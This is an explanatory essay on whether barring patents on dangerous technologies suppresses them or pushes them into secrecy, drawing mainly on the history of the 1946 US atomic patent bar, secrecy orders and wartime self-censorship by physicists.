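# Whether denying patents suppresses a dangerous technology or drives it into secrecy

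## What does denying a patent take away, and when would that stop an inventor?

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. In most fields of technology, anyone who has made something new and useful may apply for one. A few laws, called *patent bars*, exclude a whole class of inventions because they are dangerous. Since 1946, for example, the United States has barred patents on inventions that are useful only in nuclear weapons. Legislators could also write a patent bar for hazardous AI research, meaning AI methods or systems whose spread could enable serious harm, such as automated cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

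Inventors who are denied a patent may abandon the work, delay it or put less into it, which is *suppression*. They may do the work anyway but keep it secret instead of publishing it in a patent, which is a *shift to secrecy*. Or they may never have depended on patents, in which case nothing changes. Which of these happens depends largely on how much the patent was worth to the inventor and what the inventor can use instead.

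### The patent bargain

An inventor gets a patent in exchange for a public description of the invention. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 154. Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, the patent's owner may exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention until 20 years after the filing date, as long as the owner pays the fees. (Until the mid-1990s the term was 17 years from grant, which is the figure in older court decisions.) The applicant has to explain the invention in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", so that a person skilled in the field could make and use it, and the patent office publishes the explanation.

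American courts enforce this requirement. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the drug company Amgen had claimed every antibody that binds to certain spots on a protein involved in cholesterol and blocks it. Amgen had specified only 26 such antibodies, and the two methods it offered for finding the rest amounted to trial and error. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid because the patent gave readers little more than a research assignment.

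For an ordinary technology, the description of the invention is what the public gets in return for granting a patent. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), called 17 years of exclusive use a "high price" that the government accepts on the assumption that disclosure will stimulate ideas and lead to further advances. For a dangerous technology, the same description could show any reader how to make it. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, Newman and Miller's commentary on the 1946 Act, pointed out that a proper application for a device for producing bomb material would have had to include every relevant detail, which the patent office would then have published. Some opponents of the bar had vaguely proposed permanently secret patents instead. Newman and Miller thought the idea absurd, since nobody could sensibly litigate a patent that the other side was not allowed to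 read.

Denying a patent takes away the inventor's right to exclude others from using the invention and the public's access to a published description of how to make it. It does not take away permission to use the invention, because a patent never grants that permission. The US patent office (USPTO) warns owners that a patent gives them no right to make or sell their own invention; whether they may do so depends on other people's patents and on the rest of the law. According to Oklahoma State University's explanation of patents, people are ordinarily free to make and sell what they please without any grant from the government. A company that cannot patent a new weapon component may therefore still build it as far as patent law is concerned, and so may its competitors.

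### What the inventor falls back on

An inventor without a patent can still use trade secret law. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers formulas, designs, manufacturing processes and computer code. The holder can act against theft, bribery, espionage and breach of confidence, but not against a competitor who buys the product and works out how it was made (reverse engineering) or who arrives at the same idea alone. However, the holder doesn't have to publish anything, and the protection has no fixed end date.

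The facts of *Kewanee* suggest how much this is worth. Harshaw Chemical began research on crystals for radiation detectors in 1949. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it had grown a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Several employees then left for Bicron, a competitor formed in August 1969, which had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. A trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw claimed. An appeals court threw out that order, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it.

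The justices disagreed about how attractive secrecy is. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, compared a patent to a barrier and a trade secret to a sieve, and thought it very unlikely that an inventor with a patentable invention would rely on secrecy. Justice Marshall doubted this. He wrote that secrecy gives substantial protection, with no time limit, to an inventor who means to use the invention rather than license it, and he suspected that Harshaw was such a case. Denying patents would take away nearly every inventor's first choice if Burger was right, but some inventors would lose nothing they wanted if Marshall was.

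Surveys of firms mostly support Marshall's view. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, used a nationally representative survey of US businesses from 2008 to 2015 and found that firms rate ordinary patents as less important than trade secrets, trademarks or copyrights. Their shorter article, *Innovation and appropriability*, reports that most US firms consider secrecy their most important form of protection. But only 1.4 percent of firms obtain patents, and those firms account for 87 percent of research and development spending, so the typical firm's view is a poor guide to the views of the firms that do most of the research.

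*The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) examines small European firms. With a crude measure that sorted innovations into two sizes, the data supported the traditional view that firms patent their most important innovations. With a finer measure, patenting rose with an innovation's size but fell again for the largest innovations. If that pattern holds elsewhere, which is far from certain given the sample, denying patents would affect mid-sized inventions most and the largest ones less, because the owners of the largest were already inclined to keep them secret.

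### Four measures that people confuse

A patent bar is one of several ways a government can respond to a dangerous invention. These responses differ as follows.

| Measure | Can the inventor get a patent? | May the inventor publish? | May the inventor build and use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent bar | Never | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy order | Not while the order lasts | No | Yes, if use reveals nothing |
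| Classification | Not while the information is secret | No | Only within the secrecy rules |
| Ban on the activity | Possibly | Yes | No |

A secrecy order applies to a single patent application. If a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. Under the statute, as reproduced by WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), each peacetime order lasts up to a year, and the defence agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who knowingly publishes risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and may forfeit the invention. An inventor who complies can claim compensation. Unlike a permanent bar on patenting, a secrecy order only postpones the patent. Once the order ends, the patent can be granted, and the U.S. Code adds a day to its term for each day the order delayed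 it.

These orders are rare in peacetime. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts 1,171 of them among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or roughly one in 5,000. During the Second World War the rate was about one in 25. They also reach only inventors who file, and Gross points out that a firm might avoid filing for that reason. A patent bar makes this problem worse because it removes the reason to apply, so officials no longer learn from applications what private inventors are doing. The atomic weapons statute addresses this by requiring anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) to report it to the responsible commission within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it.

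Classification applies to information, whether or not anyone has applied for a patent on it. Most classified information belongs to a government or its contractors, but American nuclear law also makes a category called *Restricted Data* secret by statute, whoever produced it. Even a physicist working alone at home could in principle produce information that he may not legally share. A ban on the activity, by contrast, restricts only what people do. Under the 1946 Act, as Newman and Miller describe it, no one could manufacture an atomic weapon, or a device for producing its explosive material, without authorization from the Atomic Energy Commission, the new federal agency in charge of the field.

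American atomic law used all four together, so it is hard to separate the effect of any one of them. We therefore learn very little about patents from the fact that private citizens rarely design nuclear bombs.

### A simple model of the inventor's choice

Suppose an inventor can earn a return in three ways: $P$ from a patent, $S$ from keeping the invention secret, and $G$ from a government contract. The project costs $c$. The inventor takes the best of the three and goes ahead if it exceeds the cost:

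$$\max(P, S, G) > c$$

A patent bar deletes $P$ and, to a first approximation, changes nothing else. The inventor now goes ahead only if $\max(S, G) > c$. Here are four projects, with figures invented for the purpose:

| Project | Cost | Patent return | Secrecy return | Contract return | Without a bar | With a bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 18 | – | Secret, gain of 8 | No change |
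| B | 10 | 20 | 13 | – | Patent, gain of 10 | Secret, gain of 3 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 6 | – | Patent, gain of 6 | Dropped |
| D | 10 | – | – | 12 | State pays, gain of 2 | No change |

Project A's inventor is the kind Marshall had in mind, who would have kept the invention secret anyway. Denying patents drives Project B into secrecy and suppresses Project C. Project D continues as before because the state is paying for it. Newman and Miller put the atomic inventor in D's position. The government was the only lawful user of an atomic weapon, nobody could make one without its authorization, and the Act promised to pay for useful inventions, so they thought the loss of patent rights had "little more than semantic significance". They argued from the text of the Act, and Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee on atomic energy, so their argument shows what the Act's defenders expected, not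 how inventors responded.

B's inventor loses 7 from the bar and C's inventor loses only 6, yet C is the one that disappears. The size of an inventor's loss is therefore a bad predictor of whether the work stops, which depends on whether the fallback covers the cost.

The line between a shift to secrecy and suppression is also less firm than it looks in the table. Without a patent, B's gain falls from 10 to 3, so if the same team could gain 5 on a project in another field, it will probably switch. Risk has a similar effect. Suppose each of the first three projects has only a 60 percent chance of working, and the inventor pays the full 10 either way. B's expected return is then 12 with a patent but 7.8 in secrecy, which is less than its cost, so the bar now stops the project. A still goes ahead in secrecy, with an expected return of 10.8. C would have returned only 9.6 even with a patent,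 so nobody would have started it with or without the bar. The riskier and more expensive the research, the more often denying a patent leads an inventor to abandon a project rather than pursue it in secret.

However, barring patents on a whole class of technology may make secrecy somewhat more valuable. In an ordinary field, a firm that relies on secrecy risks a rival inventing the same thing, patenting it and shutting the firm out. The bar removes that risk, because the rival cannot get a patent either. As a result, a few projects that look like C will turn out to be B.

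### When a bar speeds a field up

The model so far has only one inventor. Suppose a second firm could improve B's invention at a cost of 10 and earn 15 from the improvement. If B's inventor holds a patent and demands a royalty of 7, the firm would be left with 8, less than the 10 it would spend, so it doesn't make the improvement. If patents are barred, nobody can demand the royalty, and the firm goes ahead. A fourth outcome is therefore that denying patents accelerates the technology, because rivals no longer fear infringement claims.

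Newman and Miller explain that the 1946 Act let a scientist build a copy of a patented cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) for nuclear research without asking the owner. The drafters intended this, partly to make it less profitable for owners to withhold improvements.

Acceleration would be the worst result for a dangerous technology. But it requires the second firm to know about the first invention, and a bar on patents gives the first inventor a strong reason to hide it. Acceleration is plausible where selling a product reveals the invention, where researchers publish for reasons unrelated to patents, or where several firms have found the same thing independently. Elsewhere, the secrecy that a bar encourages will tend to cancel the acceleration.

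### What decides between the outcomes

$S$ depends most on how easily the invention can be reverse engineered. A new mechanism will not stay secret for long if anyone can buy the product and take it apart, but a manufacturing process may stay secret for decades because the finished product often reveals little about how it was made.

A patent's value depends on whether its owner can detect copying, because the patent office does not police infringement. Owners have to find infringers themselves and sue them in federal court. That is feasible when the copy is sold in shops, but much harder when a rival quietly uses a process in its own plant. Such hidden processes are usually also easy to keep secret, so they resemble A. Denying patents can suppress mainly visible products, which are usually hard to keep secret and easier to enforce a patent on.

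Staff mobility lowers the value of secrecy even for hidden processes. Bicron hired former Harshaw employees and matched in about eight months what had taken Harshaw 17 years. Firms can respond by telling fewer people. The majority in *Kewanee* expected that without trade secret law, invention would continue at a reduced level. Firms would tighten security and pay more to the few employees who knew the secrets, and small companies would be at a disadvantage because such precautions are expensive. A patent bar leaves trade secret law in place, so its effects should be milder. But firms face the same pressures wherever the legal remedy is slow or the former employee has gone abroad.

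The chance of independent discovery makes secrecy less valuable, because the holder of a secret has no claim against someone who makes the same discovery independently. It also makes suppression harder. The Court in *Kewanee* relied on the observation that most discoveries have several discoverers, and suggested that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would probably have done so soon. When several people could make a discovery, one inventor's withdrawal delays the technology very little. This argument is weaker against a patent bar than it was in *Kewanee*, because a bar affects all the potential discoverers in a country at once. But they differ in what they can earn without a patent, and the invention still gets made if one of them can earn enough by keeping it secret.

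Denying a patent hardly matters when a government pays for the research and takes the result. Gross suggests that firms under wartime secrecy orders fared worse if they had no government customer, and the same should probably be true of firms barred from patenting. A bar would do the most harm to start-ups that have to show investors something they own.

### Telling suppression from secrecy

In August 1945, officials discussed whether to continue the wartime system of secrecy orders in peacetime. According to Gross, several feared that it would drive invention underground, delay the spread of technology and slow progress. Driving invention underground and slowing it are different effects that take different evidence to detect.

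Patent counts cannot show whether a bar prevents inventions or only keeps them unpatented. An effective bar reduces the number of patents in the class to zero by definition, whether or not the research continues. In the worked example, the bar reduces the count from two patents (B and C) to none, and one of the four inventions is lost. If C were replaced with a second project like B, the count would still fall from two to none, but every invention would still be made. Counts in neighbouring classes are not much better. Gross found that firms with many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other areas, but taken alone, that could mean either that the researchers had changed subject or only that the lawyers had stopped filing in the original areas.

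Spending, hiring and changes in products are more useful evidence, because secret work still needs money, staff, equipment and materials, and if it succeeds it usually leads to a product or lower production costs. If patents disappear from a field while spending and hiring hold steady and products keep improving, the work has probably continued in secret. If researchers leave and products stop improving, suppression is the better explanation. A decline in follow-on invention, meaning later work by others that builds on the earlier invention, is also a clue, but an ambiguous one, because it can occur whether the original invention was never made or was kept secret.

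Patent bars are harder to study than the wartime orders Gross examined. Those orders left thousands of sealed, dated applications, and the government released nearly all of them at the end of 1945. Gross could therefore count how often later patents cited inventions that certainly existed, trace when new terms from their titles first appeared in other writing, and check whether one company, Du Pont, had held back products. A bar leaves no such applications, so researchers must rely on company archives, declassified government files and the occasional lawsuit. Lawsuits are a skewed sample because they leave out firms that kept their secrets successfully. Harshaw's costs and dates, for example, are public only because its secrets leaked and it went to court.

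Projects that nobody started are even harder to find, because they leave no files. The only practical way to estimate them is to compare the field with the same field in a country that grants the patents, or with a similar field at home that the bar does not cover. For nuclear weapons, neither comparison is easy to make.

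## Did the atomic patent bar slow nuclear weapons work?

In the 21 years after Congress barred patents on atomic weapons, the American stockpile grew from nine warheads to more than 31,000, so the bar can hardly have discouraged the work seriously. It may still have hindered the programme slightly, depending on what it took away and from whom.

### What section 11 took away

The U.S. Congress put the bar in section 11 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The section reached beyond weapons to the production of fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium). It treated inventions according to their use:

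| Invention | Effect on patents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful only for making fissionable material or for atomic weapons | No new patents; old ones revoked | A bomb trigger |
| Useful for those purposes and for others | Valid, except against those purposes | A high-vacuum pump |
| Used in nuclear research | Valid, except against the research | A cyclotron |
| Used in civil atomic energy | Valid, but the Commission could compel the owner to license it for a royalty | A ship's reactor |

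An owner who lost all or part of an existing patent could claim "just compensation", but someone who invented a weapon component after 1946 could only apply for an award, which the Atomic Energy Commission "may grant".

As written, the partial loss of rights was very broad. Newman and Miller pointed out that it would cover even a stepladder or a hammer if workers used it at Oak Ridge or Hanford, the wartime production sites, but they expected this to have little effect. Pumps used in separating uranium isotopes, for example, also had ordinary industrial customers, and the Commission would probably keep buying them from the patent's owner. But it could now license another firm to make pumps for its plants without the owner's consent.

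The section that denied patents to weapons designers also helped them by exempting their research from other people's patents. Congress included the use of fissionable material for "military purposes" among the exempt fields of research. Newman and Miller read the exemption as also covering researchers with a commercial motive and large industrial laboratories that built all their own equipment. But laboratories could copy patented instruments only for themselves, not for other laboratories.

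In 1954, Congress narrowed the bar by reopening civil nuclear technology to ordinary patents, and it also dropped the research exemption. *Incentives & Awards*, a US government review from about 1976, explains that the fear of private bomb-making had faded by then. The present rule, in the U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* (2010), bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. Any other patent gives its owner no rights against use in such weapons.

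### A market with one lawful buyer

The same Act made the government the only lawful customer for a weapon invention. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, and every plant that could produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could distribute material to researchers, but never enough for a weapon. Anyone who wilfully made production equipment without a licence, or a weapon without authorization, faced up to five years in prison. Offenders who meant to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it. A separate section controlled what became known as Restricted Data.

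Congress expressly left research on atomic weapons lawful. A private inventor could study bomb design, within the secrecy rules, but could not lawfully obtain the material for a bomb, build one, or sell it to anyone except the government.

Newman and Miller's claim that such an inventor lost almost nothing by being denied a patent depends on this monopoly. Suppose an engineer had invented a better bomb trigger in 1947 and the patent office could still have granted a patent. Only the government could have taken a licence, and the engineer could not have held out for a high price, because a 1910 statute let the government use patented inventions without the owner's consent and left the Court of Claims to set the royalty. The law already excluded every competitor, so a patent would have added only a claim to reasonable payment from the government, and the Act offered payment by another route.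 A patent would also have meant publishing the trigger's design, which Congress wanted to prevent.

This reasoning seems right for weapons as long as the state monopoly lasts. The patent bar does inventors little further harm because the rest of the Act has already removed their market. If private firms could lawfully make and sell the dangerous product, a patent would be valuable again, and denying it would harm them.

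One step in the argument is weaker. Newman and Miller wrote that the inventor was "assured of a reward", but the statute only allowed the Commission to grant an award, and the courts soon showed how demanding the test was. William and Nellie Fletcher, who held patents on communication circuits and decorative lighting, applied in 1948 for royalties, compensation and an award. They claimed that about 136 institutions were using their inventions. The Commission found that the inventions had no use in weapons or in producing fissionable material, and denied having used them. In the D.C. Circuit's *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1951), the judges upheld the refusal and set four conditions for an award:

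1. The invention was useful in weapons or in producing fissionable material.
2. The inventor had no patent on which to claim compensation.
3. The inventor had disclosed it completely to the Commission or the patent office.
4. The Commission had actually used it.

The judges inferred the fourth condition, which is not in the statute. Inventors were not much worse off under it than they would have been with a patent, since a patent on a weapon the government never used would also have earned nothing. An outsider had little chance of proving use inside a secret programme, but would have faced the same difficulty in suing over a patent.

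The greater loss was that payment became discretionary. An inventor whose patent the government had used had a right to payment and could sue for it, whereas an applicant for an award had to persuade the agency that had used the invention. A court would defer to that agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. A sensible inventor would therefore have valued a possible award at less than the right to payment it replaced.

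### The opponents' case

Opponents in the House of Representatives and among patent lawyers argued that inventors would lose their incentive. Much of the debate was about socialism. The Levin Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *United States Action* (July 1946) that the bill gave the government a virtual monopoly of atomic patents, and that Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican congresswoman, thought it would open the back door to socialism. Newman and Miller recalled a former assistant commissioner of patents telling a House committee that the patent section came straight from the Soviet constitution. At one stage the House adopted a substitute that provided no secrecy for atomic inventions, although it also voted for the death penalty for unauthorized disclosure of nuclear data.

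The House-Senate conference kept the Senate's version. Senator Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, defended it there for 90 minutes, according to the Atomic Insights blog post *Best Smoking Gun Ever*, which draws on Miller's *A Law Is Passed* (1948). Millikin had concluded that only the Senate text could both preserve secrecy and serve the public interest in a field that taxpayers had paid for.

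Newman and Miller were partisans who enjoyed making their opponents look foolish, so they are unreliable judges of the opposing case. But they reported that opponents most fiercely attacked compulsory licensing, which applied to civil inventions. The incentive argument was strongest for those inventions, because firms expected to sell reactors and isotopes to private customers. The argument applies to weapons only if inventors would have privately financed bomb research in the hope of government royalties, and such inventors were probably rare.

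Congress seems to have drawn this distinction. After eight years it restored patents for civil nuclear technology but kept the bar for weapons, which suggests that legislators did not think the weapons laboratories were short of inventions.

### How the substitute reward worked

A Patent Compensation Board inside the Commission heard claims for compensation, royalties and awards. Newman and Miller thought that inventors would report their discoveries willingly only if the Commission paid fairly and quickly. Otherwise, an inventor could pretend that an invention was unfinished or that its importance to atomic energy was not obvious. They also saw that setting a price would be hard, because it would "tax the powers of a corps of clairvoyants" to estimate the profits that untried devices in an unknown field would have made if anyone had been allowed to sell them.

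The Board took on only 38 cases in about 30 years and decided 29 of them, according to *Incentives & Awards*. The median case lasted three years and four months. Six took more than five years, and one took 18. The review compares these times favourably with those of patent cases in the federal courts, but an independent inventor with no other income might still have found the wait long.

The payments were small too. The government settled four large claims for less than $1 million in total, though they involved government purchases of reactors and enriched uranium worth billions of dollars. A 1 percent royalty on only $2 billion of purchases would have been $20 million. One of the claims concerned Dunning and Booth's basic patents on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The low total doesn't prove unfairness, because the Board had to consider any defence an accused infringer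 could have raised and how much of the invention's cost public money had covered. But payments this small would not have tempted many people to start a weapons project at their own expense.

Well-known inventors also waited a long time. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) follows a patent on slowing neutrons, based on research by Enrico Fermi and his group in Rome in the 1930s. The patent's value became clear during the Second World War, but Turchetti's account of its place in the American programme runs to 1953. In *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1963), the Commission was still arguing that a time limit on lawsuits also applied to claims before the Board, which the D.C. Circuit judges called a "strange reading of the statute".

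Some claims were unfounded. In 1956 an appeals court sent back the case of a man who wanted to be recognized as the inventor who first gave the United States the formulas for the hydrogen bomb. The Board heard him and found that he had no valid claim.

*Incentives & Awards* concludes that the Board had mostly served as a substitute court and had encouraged invention only indirectly. The Commission's main effort to reward contributors was a pair of prizes, the Enrico Fermi Award and the Ernest O. Lawrence Award, which did not go through the Board. (The Board still exists, now in the Department of Energy, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.)

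The number of cases may be small because there were few outside inventors, because they thought a claim wasn't worth the trouble, or because they never learned that the government was using their work. The count also mixes old patents with new inventions, so it can't measure how many people responded to the offer of an award.

If the weapons designers had needed either patents or generous awards, the programme should have suffered after 1946, when they had neither. Most of them had no patent income to lose, because they worked for government laboratories or contractors that paid them whether or not their ideas earned royalties, and their rights usually went to the government. Newman and Miller cited testimony that inventors had assigned all the principal wartime inventions to the government, and the 1954 Act gave it ownership of inventions made under its contracts unless it waived the right.

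### What happened to the weapons

The US government has since declassified its stockpile totals:

| Year | US nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1955 | 2,422 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |
| 1967 | 31,255 |

The 1967 figure was the peak. Between 1946 and 1960 the stockpile doubled about every 15 months.

American weapon designs also changed quickly. Warhead counts don't show this, because they mainly measure production, and a country can build thousands of copies of an old design. In November 1952 the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, which was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about five tons, and by the early 1960s the smallest American warhead weighed about 50 pounds. These advances required a great deal of invention, and the people who made them had no prospect of a patent.

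After the United States, four more governments developed the bomb without offering private inventors a market for it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, Britain on 3 October 1952, France on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964. American patent law did not apply to these programmes, which were all state projects. In the Soviet Union, inventors normally received a certificate and a payment while the state kept the rights to their inventions.

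### Why a small effect would be invisible

These outcomes rule out a large suppressive effect on state weapons programmes, but not a small one. Between 1955 and 1960 the American stockpile grew by about 50 percent a year. If the bar had reduced the 1960 total by 5 percent, the programme would have been only six or seven weeks late. No one could separate a delay that short from the effects of wars, budgets and changes of president.

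There is no comparison group, because no country had private firms developing atomic bombs for profit under ordinary patent protection. The years before 1946 are a poor baseline because the wartime project also collected inventors' rights for the government. A before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of the state monopoly and the secrecy rules, which began with the same 1946 Act as the patent bar.

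If the bar suppressed anything, it was most likely work by suppliers of dual-use equipment. For example, a new vacuum pump might cost 10 to develop (the figures are invented). With a full patent, it would earn 8 from ordinary industry and 4 from the weapons plants, for a profit of 2. After 1946 the patent would no longer apply to the plants. The guaranteed return would fall to 8, and the firm would drop the pump unless it trusted the Commission to keep buying from it or to grant an award. If the firm dropped it, the plants would have to use an older pump, and stockpile figures would not show the loss. The Commission could avoid this loss by paying for the development itself, which Congress had authorized it to do through contracts and loans.

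### What did hold weapons work back

In the first years, the main shortage was plutonium and enriched uranium. The reactors at Hanford were deteriorating, and in 1946 the government shut down one of the three to preserve it. The Act also made output a political decision by requiring the President, at least once a year, to set how much fissionable material would be produced and to renew his consent to weapons production.

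Federal spending relieved the shortage. After the first Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, President Truman approved a multibillion-dollar expansion, with new reactors in South Carolina and enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio. The stockpile grew fastest later in the 1950s, when those plants were running.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of incentives, because for several years it lacked a workable design. Scientists had discussed such a weapon since the war, but the early approach failed, and in October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme. Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. About a year later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the approach that led to the 1952 test. Few people had access to the secret calculations or to the computers needed to check them, and a patent would not have given outsiders access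 to either. This weakens the argument that patents would have produced the idea sooner by drawing in more people.

During the war, officials tried the opposite policy of using patents to control the bomb, secretly seeking a government monopoly on the relevant patent rights. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that they took this seriously because the bomb was new and almost unregulated, but that patents now seem an inadequate and perhaps unnecessary way to control such a weapon.

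Diplomacy and treaties later limited nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 limited them to underground tests. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most other countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. International inspectors check compliance by accounting for uranium and plutonium.

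## Did the bar move weapons knowledge into secrecy, or was it secret already?

Nuclear weapons knowledge was secret well before the patent bar. American physicists were screening their own papers by the summer of 1940, six years before Congress acted, and the wartime bomb project filed its patent applications in secret. The main events came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1939 | French physicists publish, ending the first attempt at self-censorship |
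| June 1940 | A committee of physicists starts screening American papers on fission |
| July 1940 | Congress revives secrecy orders on patent applications |
| 1942 | The Army takes over the bomb project, which starts filing secret applications |
| November 1945 | The patent office lifts most secrecy orders but keeps those on fission |
| August 1946 | Congress creates Restricted Data and bars patents on atomic weapons |
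| 1951 | Congress extends secrecy orders to peacetime |

### How physicists censored themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, proposed early in 1939 that scientists stop publishing on uranium fission because he feared a German bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that the Columbia group nevertheless agreed in March to delay papers showing that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction conceivable. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to the journals to prove who had been first, but only cooperating laboratories would see the results.

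Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact because they doubted that everyone would keep to it and feared that losing the race to publish would cost them funding for their work on nuclear power. They published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April 1939. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

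The second attempt at secrecy went better. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactors. That spring Fermi reluctantly kept secret a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones. According to a book review in Inference (2021), the Berkeley group that discovered plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details were not published until after the war.

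The government took no part in this. When Szilard raised the matter with its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Patents hardly mattered to these physicists. They stood to lose credit for their discoveries, so Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates. Szilard also proposed extra pay for young physicists, since those who were not yet well known gave up more by staying silent.

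### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

The carbon measurement is the usual example of self-censorship working. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Sufficiently pure graphite, a form of carbon, works, as does heavy water, which was extremely scarce. German physicists concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, likewise suggests that the German effort might have gone differently.

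Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, weaken this claim considerably. They recalculated the wartime measurements on both sides. The figures below are for neutron absorption by pure carbon, in millibarns, where lower is better:

| Source of the figure | Absorption |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's theoretical estimate, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Fermi and Anderson's withheld result, April 1940 | 3.0 |
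| Bothe and Jensen's German result, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Highest workable value, by a German calculation | 7.8 |
| Modern value | 3.2 |

Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, had therefore already worked out the number that Fermi kept secret. (Fermi's measurement was probably right by accident. When the Americans repeated it in 1942, they got 4.9.) If Fermi had published, Walther Bothe would have had more reason to suspect impurities in his graphite. But just a few months later, a German colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurity as boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. In a February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the boron but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

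The Americans had a better raw material, an unusually pure petroleum coke they found in Pennsylvania, and the government commandeered the largest graphite manufacturer to process it. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was not feasible for Germany in 1942.

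Publication might have had a small effect, because a German group that was sure carbon would work in 1940 could have pressed for a purer supply before the shortages got worse. But Fermi's silence probably was not decisive. It also kept the result from allied physicists. Weart notes that the French physicists who escaped to England stayed committed to heavy water, and the British followed them.

### Secret patents on the bomb

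The bomb project continued the physicists' secrecy and made it much stricter, but it also produced many patent applications. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, counts reports on more than 5,600 inventions between 1942 and January 1947, which led to about 2,100 applications. The patent office did not examine these applications. WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* explains that officials stamped them secret and stored them in a vault.

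Early in 1946, Captain Robert Lavender, the naval officer in charge of the filings, told a Senate committee that patent applications covered the whole project, including the bomb. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, asked why anyone needed to apply for a patent on the bomb. Lavender replied that he had expected a rush of applications from outside scientists and engineers "as soon as the bomb went off". He wanted the government to file first because, when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could hold an interference, a proceeding to decide who had invented it first, and the earlier filer had a great advantage. He assured the senators that few people knew what the applications contained and that the patent office kept them in separate safes. Newman and Miller mocked him for guarding the government's legal rights at least as carefully as its secrets.

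Lavender's answer shows that the government wanted ownership. The project already kept its work secret by dividing information among its staff and using code names. Patent applications put that secrecy at risk because they explained inventions in language any engineer could follow. According to WVIA, some officials also worried that a spy could file an application on a nuclear topic and learn from the secrecy stamp that the government was interested, though apparently none tried.

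Ownership mattered because a scientist with a patent might use it to influence policy. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, made Szilard choose between signing over his patent rights and leaving. In August 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, said that controlling patents would also help keep the bomb out of enemy hands. Picker (2014) finds this hard to believe, since a country willing to attack the United States would hardly respect its patents. Wellerstein, who has studied the project's patent filings closely, told WVIA that they had basically no effect on history.

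The fission applications stayed sealed when the patent office released most other secret applications at the end of 1945. Gross reports that fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained, most of them on nuclear inventions. The government's own weapon inventions were therefore already secret when Congress barred weapons patents eight months later, so the bar could not have driven them into secrecy.

### What the bar changed

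The same Act created Restricted Data. McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. According to Quist, the two proved hard to separate, and news of Soviet espionage in Canada and the United States strengthened the case for tight control. The final version covered nearly everything about atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and nuclear power. Such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret without an official having to decide so.

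Under ordinary patent law, someone who invented a new bomb component could have qualified for a patent, which required publication, but the Restricted Data rules forbade publication. Congress removed the conflict by abolishing the right to such a patent.

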